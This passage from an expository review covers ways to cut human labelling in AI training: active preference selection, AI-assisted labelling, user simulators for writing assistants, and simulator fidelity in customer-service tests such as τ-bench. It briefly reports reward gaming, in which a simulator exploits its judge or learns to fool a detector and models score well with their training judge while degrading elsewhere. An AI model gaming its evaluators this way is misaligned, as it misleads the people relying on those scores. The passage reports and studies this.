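The comparison between methods is fair in some respects. Both learned from the same simulator, and the offline method was judged by its best saved version. The team also made the simulator much larger than the models learning from it, because real preferences may be more complex than a small model can represent. But a win rate from this simulator shows only how quickly a method learns the simulator's preferences. Oh and colleagues found that a model can score well with the judge it trained with while getting worse in other ways, though their most severe failures involved a far weaker judge.

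The simulated choices also exactly follow the Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model assumes. Real people may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They also get tired and may change their standards as they see more answers. Any of this could make labels less informative, and might do more harm to a method that relies on precise uncertainty estimates than to one that doesn't.

Choosing pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving, since the offline method also lacks the frequent updates and the positive term. Asghari and colleagues tested an intermediate version that updates both models after every batch but picks two of the 16 answers at random. It did much better than offline training, though not as well as the full method.

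The researchers also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion with offline training, a 1,000-fold saving. They get this by fitting a curve to each method's win rate w after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − ½·(n/a)^(−b)

The constant a is the number of labels at which the win rate is 50%, and b determines how fast the losses shrink after that. Setting the two curves equal shows how many offline labels match n labels with the new method. The saving, which is that number divided by n, grows in proportion to n raised to the power (b/b′ − 1), where b′ is the offline method's constant. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold saving at a million imply that b is about 2.2 times b′. If b were 1.8 times b′, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

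A billion labels is 5,000 times the largest number used for offline training in the headline result. The formula also assumes that, with enough labels, both methods would win every time. In the 2024 experiments, every method's win rate seemed to level off below 100%, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the limited size of the reward model. If offline training levels off too, no number of labels would make it catch up, and if both methods do, the saving has no clear meaning beyond that point. Unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured in the simulation, the 1,000-fold saving depends on the curve continuing far beyond the data.

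### Other ways to choose comparisons

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the size of the uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which pair to ask about. Suppose the reward model estimates that the first answer in one pair leads by between 1 and 5, and that the difference in another pair lies between −0.5 and 1. The first range is wider, but the winner of that pair is already clear. Zhao and Jun's rule measures how far each range extends past zero on its shorter side, which gives 0.5 for the second pair, and selects the pair with the highest value.

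They prove that this can save many labels. If 99 of 100 unrelated pairs have a reward difference of 1 and the other has a difference of 0.1, a rule that reduces uncertainty equally everywhere needs about 100/0.1², or 10,000, labels, while theirs needs about 100 + 1/0.1², or 200. These figures leave out constants and logarithms.

The Google DeepMind rule already has some of this advantage, because it compares probabilities rather than rewards. The range from 1 to 5 corresponds to probabilities between 73% and 99%, and the range from −0.5 to 1 to between 38% and 73%, so the second pair has the wider spread. Zhao and Jun's aim of predicting every choice correctly may also be stricter than training requires, because a chat model loses little by favouring the worse of two nearly equal answers.

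Lopsided pairs cause a different problem. If one answer is correct and the other wrong, almost everyone picks the correct one. With a reward difference of 5, people would choose the worse answer about once in 150 comparisons, so a hundred labels would hardly be enough to distinguish a difference of 5 from one of 7. According to *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, the number of labels that earlier online methods need grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The paper proposes a method for which it grows only polynomially.

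When labels are very scarce, even a simple scheme for choosing which pairs to compare may help. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) ran comparisons like a Swiss chess tournament, in which players with similar records meet, and added an estimate of how much each comparison would reveal. This significantly outperformed random pairs and their other methods.

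The widest test of selection rules is a reason to be cautious about seeking uncertainty. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt and compared nine rules for choosing a pair of those answers. An AI judge labeled the pairs. They then used each set of pairs to train a chat model by DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gain on standard tests, in percentage points, for seven of the rules. Differences under 0.8 points for chat models and 2 points for reward models could be due to chance.

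| Pair chosen for each prompt | Answers judged | Chat model gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One probably good, one probably bad | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst according to the judge | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| A large and a small model from one family | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

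Choosing pairs with uncertain outcomes worked worse than choosing at random for chat models and about as well for reward models. Pairs with a large expected gap in quality worked well for both, even though their outcomes are easy to predict and so carry little information as measured by H(p). Melikidze and colleagues suggest that a clear gap gives a cleaner training signal. DPO also uses the answers as examples of what to write and what to avoid, so pairing a good answer with a bad one can be useful even when the label is easy to predict.

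The method in the last row uses no judgments at all and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It gave the highest gain for chat models, but this advantage shrank with training methods other than DPO. The reward model trained on the same pairs was by far the worst.

Two of the rules are designed to find a quality gap but require judging only two answers. Chat models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected with these rules beat those trained on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in data was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full set without active selection.

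Oh and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion. Their rule first picks prompts on which the chat model's answers are least predictable, then picks pairs of answers with a large gap in the reward implied by DPO. Across several small models and judges, the rule did not consistently improve the win rate over random choice, and each round of selecting and training took about 20 times as long. Its main benefit was stability. With one judge, training a small Gemma model on random pairs lowered its scores on the standard tests by 9.6 points on average, because some runs collapsed. The drop almost disappeared when the model trained on selected pairs.

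The two studies differ most in the answers available to choose from. Thirty models of very different quality produce pairs with large gaps, whereas answers from a single model may be so similar that it hardly matters which pairs are chosen. Oh and colleagues also trained without a separate reward model, which Asghari and colleagues had tried but could not make competitive with their own method. So the negative result applies to one selection rule used with DPO on models of up to seven billion parameters, and does not contradict the tenfold saving. Neither study collected labels from people, and we don't know which rule would save the most human time.

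### Leaving the easy pairs to AI

Developers can also reduce human work by having an AI label most of the pairs. In an early example from 2022, Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on AI judgments of whether answers were harmless and human judgments of whether they were helpful, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025).

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, divide the work by difficulty instead. Their method looks for the pairs that the AI probably got wrong and sends those to people:

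1. A general-purpose language model labels every pair, following a description of the task, the user's principles and a few examples.
2. A reward model trains on these labels. For each pair, a program then calculates the *margin*, which is the predicted reward of the labelled winner minus that of the loser.
3. The program sorts the pairs by margin. It accepts the AI's label where the margin is high, and reverses the label where the margin is strongly negative.
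4. People label pairs with low margins, starting just above the ones that the program reversed.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels together with the AI labels that are most likely to be right, and the process repeats.

The margin can reveal mistakes because the reward model learns the patterns that most labels share. If the AI usually picks accurate summaries but once picked an inaccurate one, the reward model will probably favour the other summary in that pair, and the margin will be low or negative.

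Xu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a large set of comparisons between chat answers, and TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries. With 6 to 7% of the human labels, the method produced labels about as accurate as full human annotation. Chat models trained by DPO on the resulting data did better than those trained on the fully human-labelled sets. The researchers credit this to how the method selects data.

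If the AI made many mistakes, people cannot have corrected them all directly. For example, if the AI got 20% of the labels wrong and people relabeled 7%, at least 13% would still be wrong. The rest of the improvement has to come from the repeated training, in which the reward model learns from the human corrections and re-sorts pairs that nobody has checked.

The method works less well if the AI makes the same mistake consistently. For example, an AI that always preferred longer summaries would teach the reward model to prefer them too. Pairs labeled this way would then have high margins, and the program would accept the labels without human review. As a safeguard, people check less than 0.1% of the pairs, sampled from those with high margins. This would reveal an AI that had misunderstood the whole task, but it could easily miss a mistake limited to one uncommon kind of answer.

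## Writing assistants: training against simulated users

Comparisons usually cover a single answer to a single prompt, so training on them does little to reward a chat model for asking questions. Suppose someone asks for a blog post about a football match without saying whether it should be funny or serious. An assistant that guesses will be right half the time, for an average score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A clarifying question scores 0 on that turn because it produces no post. But if the person answers it, the next draft will suit them, and the whole conversation might score 0.9 after subtracting 0.1 for the extra time.

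An assistant can learn the value of a question by trial and error only if someone replies. One training run in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) took about 96,000 conversations with up to five user messages each. People in the study took a median of 78 seconds to write a message. At that pace, people would have needed up to 10,400 hours to write the user messages for one of the study's 16 runs, which would have cost up to $156,000 at the study's rate of $15 an hour.

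Researchers therefore use a *user simulator*, a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation. Training usually goes like this:

1. A program gives the simulator a goal, such as getting a funny post about last night's match. The assistant does not see the goal.
2. The simulator and the assistant exchange messages until the simulator ends the conversation or they reach a limit.
3. A judge, usually another language model that knows the goal, scores the conversation.
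4. Reinforcement learning makes the replies in high-scoring conversations more likely.

The simulator has the same role as the human model in the Minecraft assistance game, and its errors have similar effects. Suppose users answer the question about the football post with probability q. If they ignore it, the assistant has wasted their time and still has to guess, an outcome worth 0.4. Asking is then worth 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q), which is more than 0.5 only if q is above 0.2. A simulated user who answers every question will teach the assistant to ask even people who never reply.

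### CollabLLM and UserRL

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had GPT-4o-mini play users who wanted a document, a piece of code or the answer to a maths problem. To score a single reply, their program simulates how the conversation might continue, usually for two more turns, and averages this sum over the continuations:

task success − length penalty + engagement

Task success measures how well the result matches a reference, such as a published article that the simulated user secretly has in mind. The penalty grows with the amount of text, up to 1, and a judge model rates engagement from 0 to 1. A good question can earn a high reward because its benefits appear in the simulated turns that follow.

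The assistant was a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. In simulated tests, the version trained with DPO on fresh conversations solved 16.5% of the maths problems, compared with 12.5% for the original model when instructed to ask questions. The share of coding problems solved rose from 11% to 13%. The judge's engagement rating, which was part of the reward, rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 in document writing. On a separate question-answering test, the trained assistant asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it also asked unnecessarily on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

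Wu and colleagues then had 201 people each write a document with one of three assistants. People who used the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original model, and finished 10.4% sooner. One complaint was that the trained assistant asked for information people had already given.

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces eight environments, including ones for booking travel, persuading a user, and guessing what the user is thinking of. A language model writes the user's messages, and rules track most of the progress. An assistant with eight billion parameters, trained in five of the environments, averaged 0.57 across all eight, compared with 0.31 for a model four times its size without this training and 0.47 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

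The trained assistants did better at two guessing games when the user was a person than when it was GPT-4o. In one game, the larger assistant succeeded 78% of the time with people and 56% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o mostly replied "yes", "no" or "maybe", whereas people treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints. The comparison includes only trained assistants, so it does not show how much the training helped.

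Qian and colleagues also found that an assistant did better when GPT-4o played the user during training than when the smaller Qwen3-32B did. But GPT-4o also played the user in the test, so the assistant may have done better only because it was tested with the same simulated user it had trained with.

### Changing only the simulator

Suh and colleagues measured the simulator's effect directly. They trained the same assistant, Qwen2.5 with three billion parameters, with the same algorithm and the same two judge models, and changed only the simulated user. All four simulators in the main comparison came from one model with 14 billion parameters:

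- *Plain role-play.* The model follows written instructions to act as a user, for example by being vague at first and making occasional mistakes. The instructions come from CollabLLM.
- *Role-play with a real opening.* A real user's first message starts the conversation, and the model writes the rest.
- *Role-play with personas.* The conversation again has a real opening, and the model also gets a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience or careless typing.
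- *Fine-tuned.* The conversation has a real opening, and a model trained on real users' messages writes the rest.

The real messages come from WildChat, an archive of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Suh and colleagues started with 838,000 conversations and removed duplicates, non-English conversations, and prompts that many users had copied and pasted. They used 268,636 of the remaining 301,396 conversations to train the simulator.

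The fine-tuning is behavioural cloning, with messages as the actions. The model is given the conversation so far and a short summary of the user's goal, and learns to predict the user's next message or that the user will leave. Another language model wrote the summaries from the WildChat conversations. All four simulators used these summaries, so even plain role-play took its goals from real users.

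### What people preferred

In the final test, 283 people each chose a topic for a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, and worked on it for at least five turns. On each turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side, without knowing which assistant wrote which, and continued from the reply they preferred. At least 90 people tested each pair of assistants. Ties count as half a win.

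| Comparison | Wins for the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play training vs no training | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator vs no training | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator vs plain role-play training | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training against plain role-play made no detectable difference to people, while training against the fine-tuned simulator produced an assistant that won about seven times for every five losses. Participants often described that assistant's writing as personal and attentive to context, though some found it too long or too literary. They praised the role-play-trained assistant for thoroughness but often said it was stiff and used too many bullet points.

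The study took roughly 190 hours of people's time, at the expected 40 minutes per person, and cost about $2,800. The only role-play simulator it included was the plain version, which also wrote its own opening messages. The human results therefore do not separate the benefit of a real first message from the benefit of realistic later replies.

The null result for role-play appears to contradict CollabLLM, whose participants preferred an assistant trained with a role-played user, but the two projects differed in more than the simulator. CollabLLM trained a larger assistant on the kind of document task that people later tested, and explicitly rewarded brevity and engagement. An assistant could learn to be brief from almost any simulated user. Suh and colleagues rewarded only helpfulness, as rated by the judges. Their experiment shows that real messages make a better simulator when everything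 else is equal, but it doesn't rule out that role-play can help.

### WildBench and larger simulators

To compare more assistants, Suh and colleagues used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations held out from WildChat. The assistant writes only the last reply in each conversation. Three AI models that had no part in the training then vote on whether the reply satisfies each item on a checklist that averages 11 items.

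| Simulated user in training | Wins over untrained assistant | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Plain role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play with a real opening | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 68.4% | 61.5% |

The win rates have margins of error of about 2.7 points. Real openings closed a good part of the gap between plain role-play and the fine-tuned simulator, and personas added little. In direct comparisons, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with personas 58.5% of the time. The ranking was the same for an even smaller assistant, with 1.5 billion parameters.

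The choice of simulator mattered most in open-ended work. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator satisfied 12.9 percentage points more checklist items in creative writing than the one trained with plain role-play, and 10.2 points more in editing. The two assistants did not differ significantly in maths and coding. Those tasks usually have a correct answer, and practice with realistic users does little to help a model find it.

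To test whether stronger language models play users more convincingly, Suh and colleagues gave the persona role to newer models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The resulting assistants satisfied 57.5% and 59.2% of the checklist items, compared with 57.7% for the assistant trained with the original persona model. The researchers conclude that scale does not help role-play, though by their own margins the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter model narrowly beat the one trained with the newer 14-billion-parameter model, in 53.3% of comparisons.

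Scale helped the fine-tuned simulator more. Assistants trained against versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. Most of the gain came with the largest version, whose assistant beat the 14-billion version's in 56.8% of comparisons. Larger fine-tuned models also predicted unseen users' messages more accurately. Fine-tuning trains a larger model to use its extra capacity to imitate people, whereas a larger role-playing model may just write more fluently.

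### Assistants that overfit to their simulator

Role-played users tend to be cooperative and well organised, and they respond to the same reply in much the same way each time. Real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps, get frustrated and leave. The role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation, while the fine-tuned one usually predicted correctly when the real user had stopped. An assistant that trains with role-played users therefore practises in a narrow range of conversations.

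To test whether the assistants had learned to suit only one simulator, Suh and colleagues paired each assistant with all the other simulators. They also added a simulator that none of the assistants had trained with, fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations with different chat models. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100, which are comparable only within a row because some simulated users are easier to please.

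| Simulated user in the test | No training | Plain role-play | Real opening | Personas | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with a real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

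The assistant trained with plain role-played users did as well as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator when both were tested with a plain role-played user, but it scored 9.6 points lower when they were tested with the fine-tuned simulator. Earlier projects often tested an assistant with the same kind of simulator it had trained with, which would not have shown this difference.

When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, an assistant trained on role-play with real openings also fell further behind with each turn, but the gap stayed about the same with a role-played user. This resembles the way errors compound in a driving model trained by imitation. In the study with people, the fine-tuned simulator's assistant also tended to win more often in later turns, though the samples for individual turns were small.

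Suh and colleagues propose tests across simulators as a cheaper substitute for studies with people. These tests ranked the assistants in the right order but exaggerated the gains. When tested with the fine-tuned simulated user, the assistant trained on plain role-play scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, yet people had no preference between the two. The tests used the same judge models as the training, so some of the 12 points may come from learning what those judges score highly.

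Other shortcuts are no more dependable. The researchers compared each simulator's messages with real ones on nine measures. Simulators that were closer to people in meaning, message length and when they left the conversation generally produced better assistants, but those that were closer in word length or capitalisation did not.

### What the archive saves

The fine-tuned simulator needs far more human data than the half-hour of driving or the few dozen Overcooked games, but nobody had to record it for this purpose because WildChat's users had already written the messages for their own tasks. Hiring people to write even one message for each of the 268,636 training conversations would take about 5,800 hours at the pace of the human study and cost about $87,000.

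The archive is also reusable. Suh and colleagues used it to train simulators of three sizes and assistants of two sizes, and to supply goals and opening messages, without recruiting anyone until the final test. They did not vary the number of conversations, so their results do not show how few would be enough.

An archive may go out of date as people and chat models change. In the test with later conversations, the assistant trained on the older archive kept its lead, which is encouraging. However, as the assistant improves, its replies look less like those of GPT-3.5, and the simulator, being a clone, may respond to them in ways no person would. Suh and colleagues suggest either starting from real conversations at various points and simulating only a few turns, or occasionally collecting new conversations with the improved assistant and retraining the simulator. Retraining would follow the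 same loop as in table tennis and would again require people.

Developers can also use the archive without a simulator. In another experiment, the assistant trained by writing single replies to real WildChat conversations, and the same judges scored each reply. It then satisfied 61.0% of the checklist items on WildBench, almost the same as the 61.5% after training with the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench favours the single-reply method because it also tests single replies to real conversations, so asking a well-timed question doesn't raise the score. In tests with simulated users, the assistant trained on whole conversations led by 0.9 to 2.2 points, but those tests favour training with the simulator. No human evaluation compared the two methods, so it remains unclear how much the simulated conversations add to the archive itself.

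The assistants were also far smaller than the chat models most people use, and a larger assistant may already cope with awkward users. The study with people covered only writing, and all the conversations were in English.

### Better simulators

An ordinary fine-tuned simulator learns to reproduce the message a user actually sent, though the same person could reasonably have sent many others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead reward a simulator for writing something the user could have written. A judge model reads some of the person's earlier messages, then sees the real reply and the simulated one in random order. It gives a score s from 1, if the real reply is clearly the human one, to 7, if the simulated reply seems clearly human. The reward is

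(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 4 means a toss-up and gives a reward of 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all give 0.67, so the simulator gets no extra reward for seeming much more human than the person. Early versions without this limit learned to exploit the judge.

The researchers then asked 360 people to pick the real reply from each pair. In chat conversations, participants picked the simulated reply 57% of the time when the simulator was trained with the new reward, and 49% of the time when it had only ordinary fine-tuning. A perfect imitation would be picked half the time, so the ordinary simulator was already about indistinguishable from real users, and the new one seemed slightly more human than they did. In Reddit discussions, the new reward raised the rate from 41% to 50%. Wang and colleagues leave training assistants with their simulator to future work.

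A convincing simulator can still forget what it wanted. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, start with a model fine-tuned on WildChat and train it further with the reward

quality × (coverage + naturalness + ending)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the goal's details that the simulator conveys. Naturalness is 1 if a small detector network classifies the messages as a real person's, and 0 if not. Ending adds 0.2 if the simulator leaves after it has said everything and subtracts 0.2 if it leaves too early. A simulator that puts every detail into its first message and then leaves gets 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2 if the detector classifies its messages as simulated. One that conveys 80% of the details, passes the detector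 and never formally leaves gets 0.8 + 1 + 0 = 1.8.

When the detector was not updated during training, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 steps by writing fewer, longer messages. Gul and colleagues therefore retrain the detector every 25 steps on equal numbers of the simulator's latest conversations and real ones.

In the evaluation of UserLM-2.0, a conversation counts as valid if it passes the quality check, ends properly, covers at least 80% of the goal and fools at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the simulator from Suh and colleagues. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model playing the user from instructions, fooled a detector only 10.2% of the time, which again suggests that greater ability does not make a model act more like a user. Although the simulator from Suh and colleagues scored low, an assistant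 trained with it still improved for real people. A simulator that wanders off task may therefore be more of a problem for testing an assistant than for training one.

Real conversations can also improve a role-played user without changing the model's weights. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) used logs of people working with coding agents to refine the instructions for a simulated user and to write profiles of different kinds of user. They turned programming problems into conversations in which the requirements emerge gradually, and trained assistants to write the final reply. Automatic tests checked the code. After training, an assistant with four billion parameters solved 43.2% of problems presented this way, up from 23.0%.

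The real logs contributed little to that gain. With a fixed set of instructions and no profiles, the assistant solved 42.7%, compared with 29.2% after training on the same problems in a single message. On a separate set of 109 tasks based on real coding sessions, the logs raised the share solved reliably from 12.8% to 16.5%, a difference of four tasks. Simulated users also supplied the conversations in both tests. The logs' small effect fits the WildBench results, where the choice of simulator made no significant difference in coding.

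## Customer service: using a few real users to check and correct simulated ones

Developers use simulated users to test agents as well as to train them. In customer service, test results depend heavily on what the customer says. An agent can't change a flight until the customer tells it which booking to look up, and a customer who gives the number without being asked makes the job easier.

τ-bench, released in 2024, is a widely used test of this kind. It has 115 retail tasks, such as exchanging an order, and 50 airline tasks, such as cancelling a flight. For each task, a user simulator receives a customer's details, goal and constraints, which the agent does not see. The agent has a database, tools for searching and changing it, and a set of company policies, and has to get everything else from the simulated customer. Afterwards, a program checks whether the database is in exactly the expected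 state and gives the agent a pass or a fail, with no partial credit.

### Replacing the simulator with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran the test with people in place of the simulator. They recruited 451 adults in the US to play the customer and then rate the agent, and ran each of the 165 tasks three times, for 495 conversations in all. They also ran the tasks with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, passed 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose language models as the customer, up to 77.8%.

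Simulated customers made the agent's job easier by being polite, wordy and forthcoming. GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed just a name and postcode when the agent asked for details, and needed eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o explained itself in full sentences and needed three. Simulated customers also rarely complained when something went wrong. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes this as a model reverting to the helpful assistant role it was trained for.

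The simulators also rated the agent too favorably. GPT-5.1, which Zhou and colleagues examined most closely, overrated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%, but slightly underrated its task completion.

The program's grading also has problems, which using real customers does not fix. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program failed, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those the program passed. Some participants may not have noticed a wrong entry in the database, but the program also fails an agent that solves the problem in an unexpected way.

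### The User-Sim Index

To summarise how closely a simulator matches people, Zhou and colleagues average six scores out of 100 into a User-Sim Index. Four of them describe behaviour: communication style, how customers give information, how they clarify things, and how they react to errors. Each combines several simple measures, such as the share of messages with a polite expression. If a measure is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

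100 · 2·min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's politeness therefore scores 100 · 2 · 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 48, and its rate of short messages scores 7.

The fifth score measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The last is based on *calibration error*, which measures how far the agent's success rate with the simulator is from its success rate with people. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty, find the gap between the two rates in each band, and average the gaps. An error of 0.1 means the simulated success rate is off by 10 percentage points on average. The score in the index is 100 · (1 − error).

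The table shows six of the simulators. The top row compares the three groups of people with one another, which gives a realistic ceiling.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
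| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 73.3 | 0.125 | 69.5 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all 31 simulators, at 76.0. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers better. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the much smaller GPT-4o-mini at 72.1.

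The overall index is a poor guide for someone who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest indices but the smallest calibration error of any simulator, about the same as the difference between groups of people. GPT-5.1's index was 13 points higher, and its calibration error was twice as large.

The behavioural scores are also crude. The score for reactions to errors counts phrases like "this is unacceptable" anywhere in the conversation, without checking that the agent had made an error. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a different team (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or pursuing the wrong goal, and checked whether existing measures gave the faulty users lower scores. The behavioural index detected none of the faults, while sets of measures from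 three other projects detected five or six. The users in this test were commissioning apps and other digital work, so the result may not carry over fully to customer service. But an index that averages over many conversations can easily miss a simulated customer who sounds realistic while asking for the wrong thing.

Asking the simulator to behave more like a person lowered the index from 70.9 to 64.6 and raised the calibration error from 0.18 to 0.29 in a trial on 50 tasks. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. Its polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But its uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%.

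### Whose behaviour simulators misjudge

An average over all customers can hide large differences between groups. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested the same GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

They first changed only the simulator. The agent's success rate over all 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two agents differed by that much, it would look like real progress.

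To choose tasks for the study with people, Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer, then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. Most groups had about 40 participants, who did four tasks each. This table covers the participants aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
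| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

With simulated customers, the agent's success rate on these tasks was 50%, so the simulator overestimated it for every group, though only slightly for young speakers of Standard American English. The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two US dialect groups was. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, where the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. Across all ages, the calibration error was 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for African American Vernacular English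 speakers. The study recruited only White participants for one dialect group and only Black participants for the other, so it can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

Seshadri and colleagues also found that the simulator underestimated success on the hardest tasks. US participants succeeded in 31% of attempts at tasks where all five simulated runs had failed. Part of that gap would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the same five runs determined both which tasks were included and their simulated success rate. A task with a true success rate of 15% has a 44% chance of failing five times in a row and being counted as a 0% task. This selection effect does not explain the differences between groups, because all groups did the same tasks.

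Simulation can also lead developers to work on the wrong problem. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people, and judged who was at fault. In the simulated conversations, the agent alone was at fault in 49% of cases and the customer alone in 40%. With real people, the figures were 24% and 62%, and the customer's errors were usually misunderstandings or a failure to follow all of the instructions. Handling misunderstandings well would therefore do little to raise an agent's score in simulation.

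Changes to the simulator's instructions reduced calibration error for some groups and raised it for others. Limiting the simulator's politeness reduced the error by 6.2 points for Indian participants but raised it by 2.4 points for US speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but using a Kenyan name and city raised the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

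### Why a simulator trained on real users scored badly

UserLM-8B learned to simulate users from messages that real people had sent to chatbots, but its index is only 62.0. This seems to conflict with the writing experiments, where a simulator fine-tuned on such messages was the better training partner. There are at least three possible reasons.

A user who wants help with writing needs only a general goal, whereas a τ-bench customer has to follow a detailed script and give the right order number at the right moment. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results of UserLM-8B and similar models to weak instruction-following. They did not test this directly, but the details are consistent with it. UserLM-8B used nearly twice as many codes and numbers per message as people did, sounded certain in 11% of its messages, compared with 1% for people, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer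 service agent. Its reactions to errors, which depend less on the script, were the third most human-like of the 31 simulators.

*Model size.* Eight billion parameters is small, but Qwen2.5-7B is slightly smaller, was not specially trained to simulate users, and scored 69.5. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) at the telecoms company Orange fine-tuned a model with only half a billion parameters on 87,677 real technical support chats. Sixteen of their colleagues then compared pairs of conversations without knowing which were real. On an Elo scale for realism, the real chats scored 1111, the small model's 1103 and GPT-4o-mini's 845. This suggests that a very small model can sound like a customer if it is trained on real customer chats. However, it did not have to follow a τ-bench script, and a classifier could still tell its conversations from real ones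 98% of the time.

The index measures resemblance to people, while the writing experiments measured how much an assistant improved after practising with the simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show that even resemblance and accuracy in predicting success don't always go together. A simulator could plausibly score badly on the index and still be good to practise with, but none of these studies trained a customer service agent against UserLM-8B and then tested the agent with people.

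The most likely explanation is that chatbot messages differ from scripted customer service, which suggests collecting a modest amount of human data from the task itself. The evidence is strongest against size as the main reason.

### Evolving customers from 312 conversations

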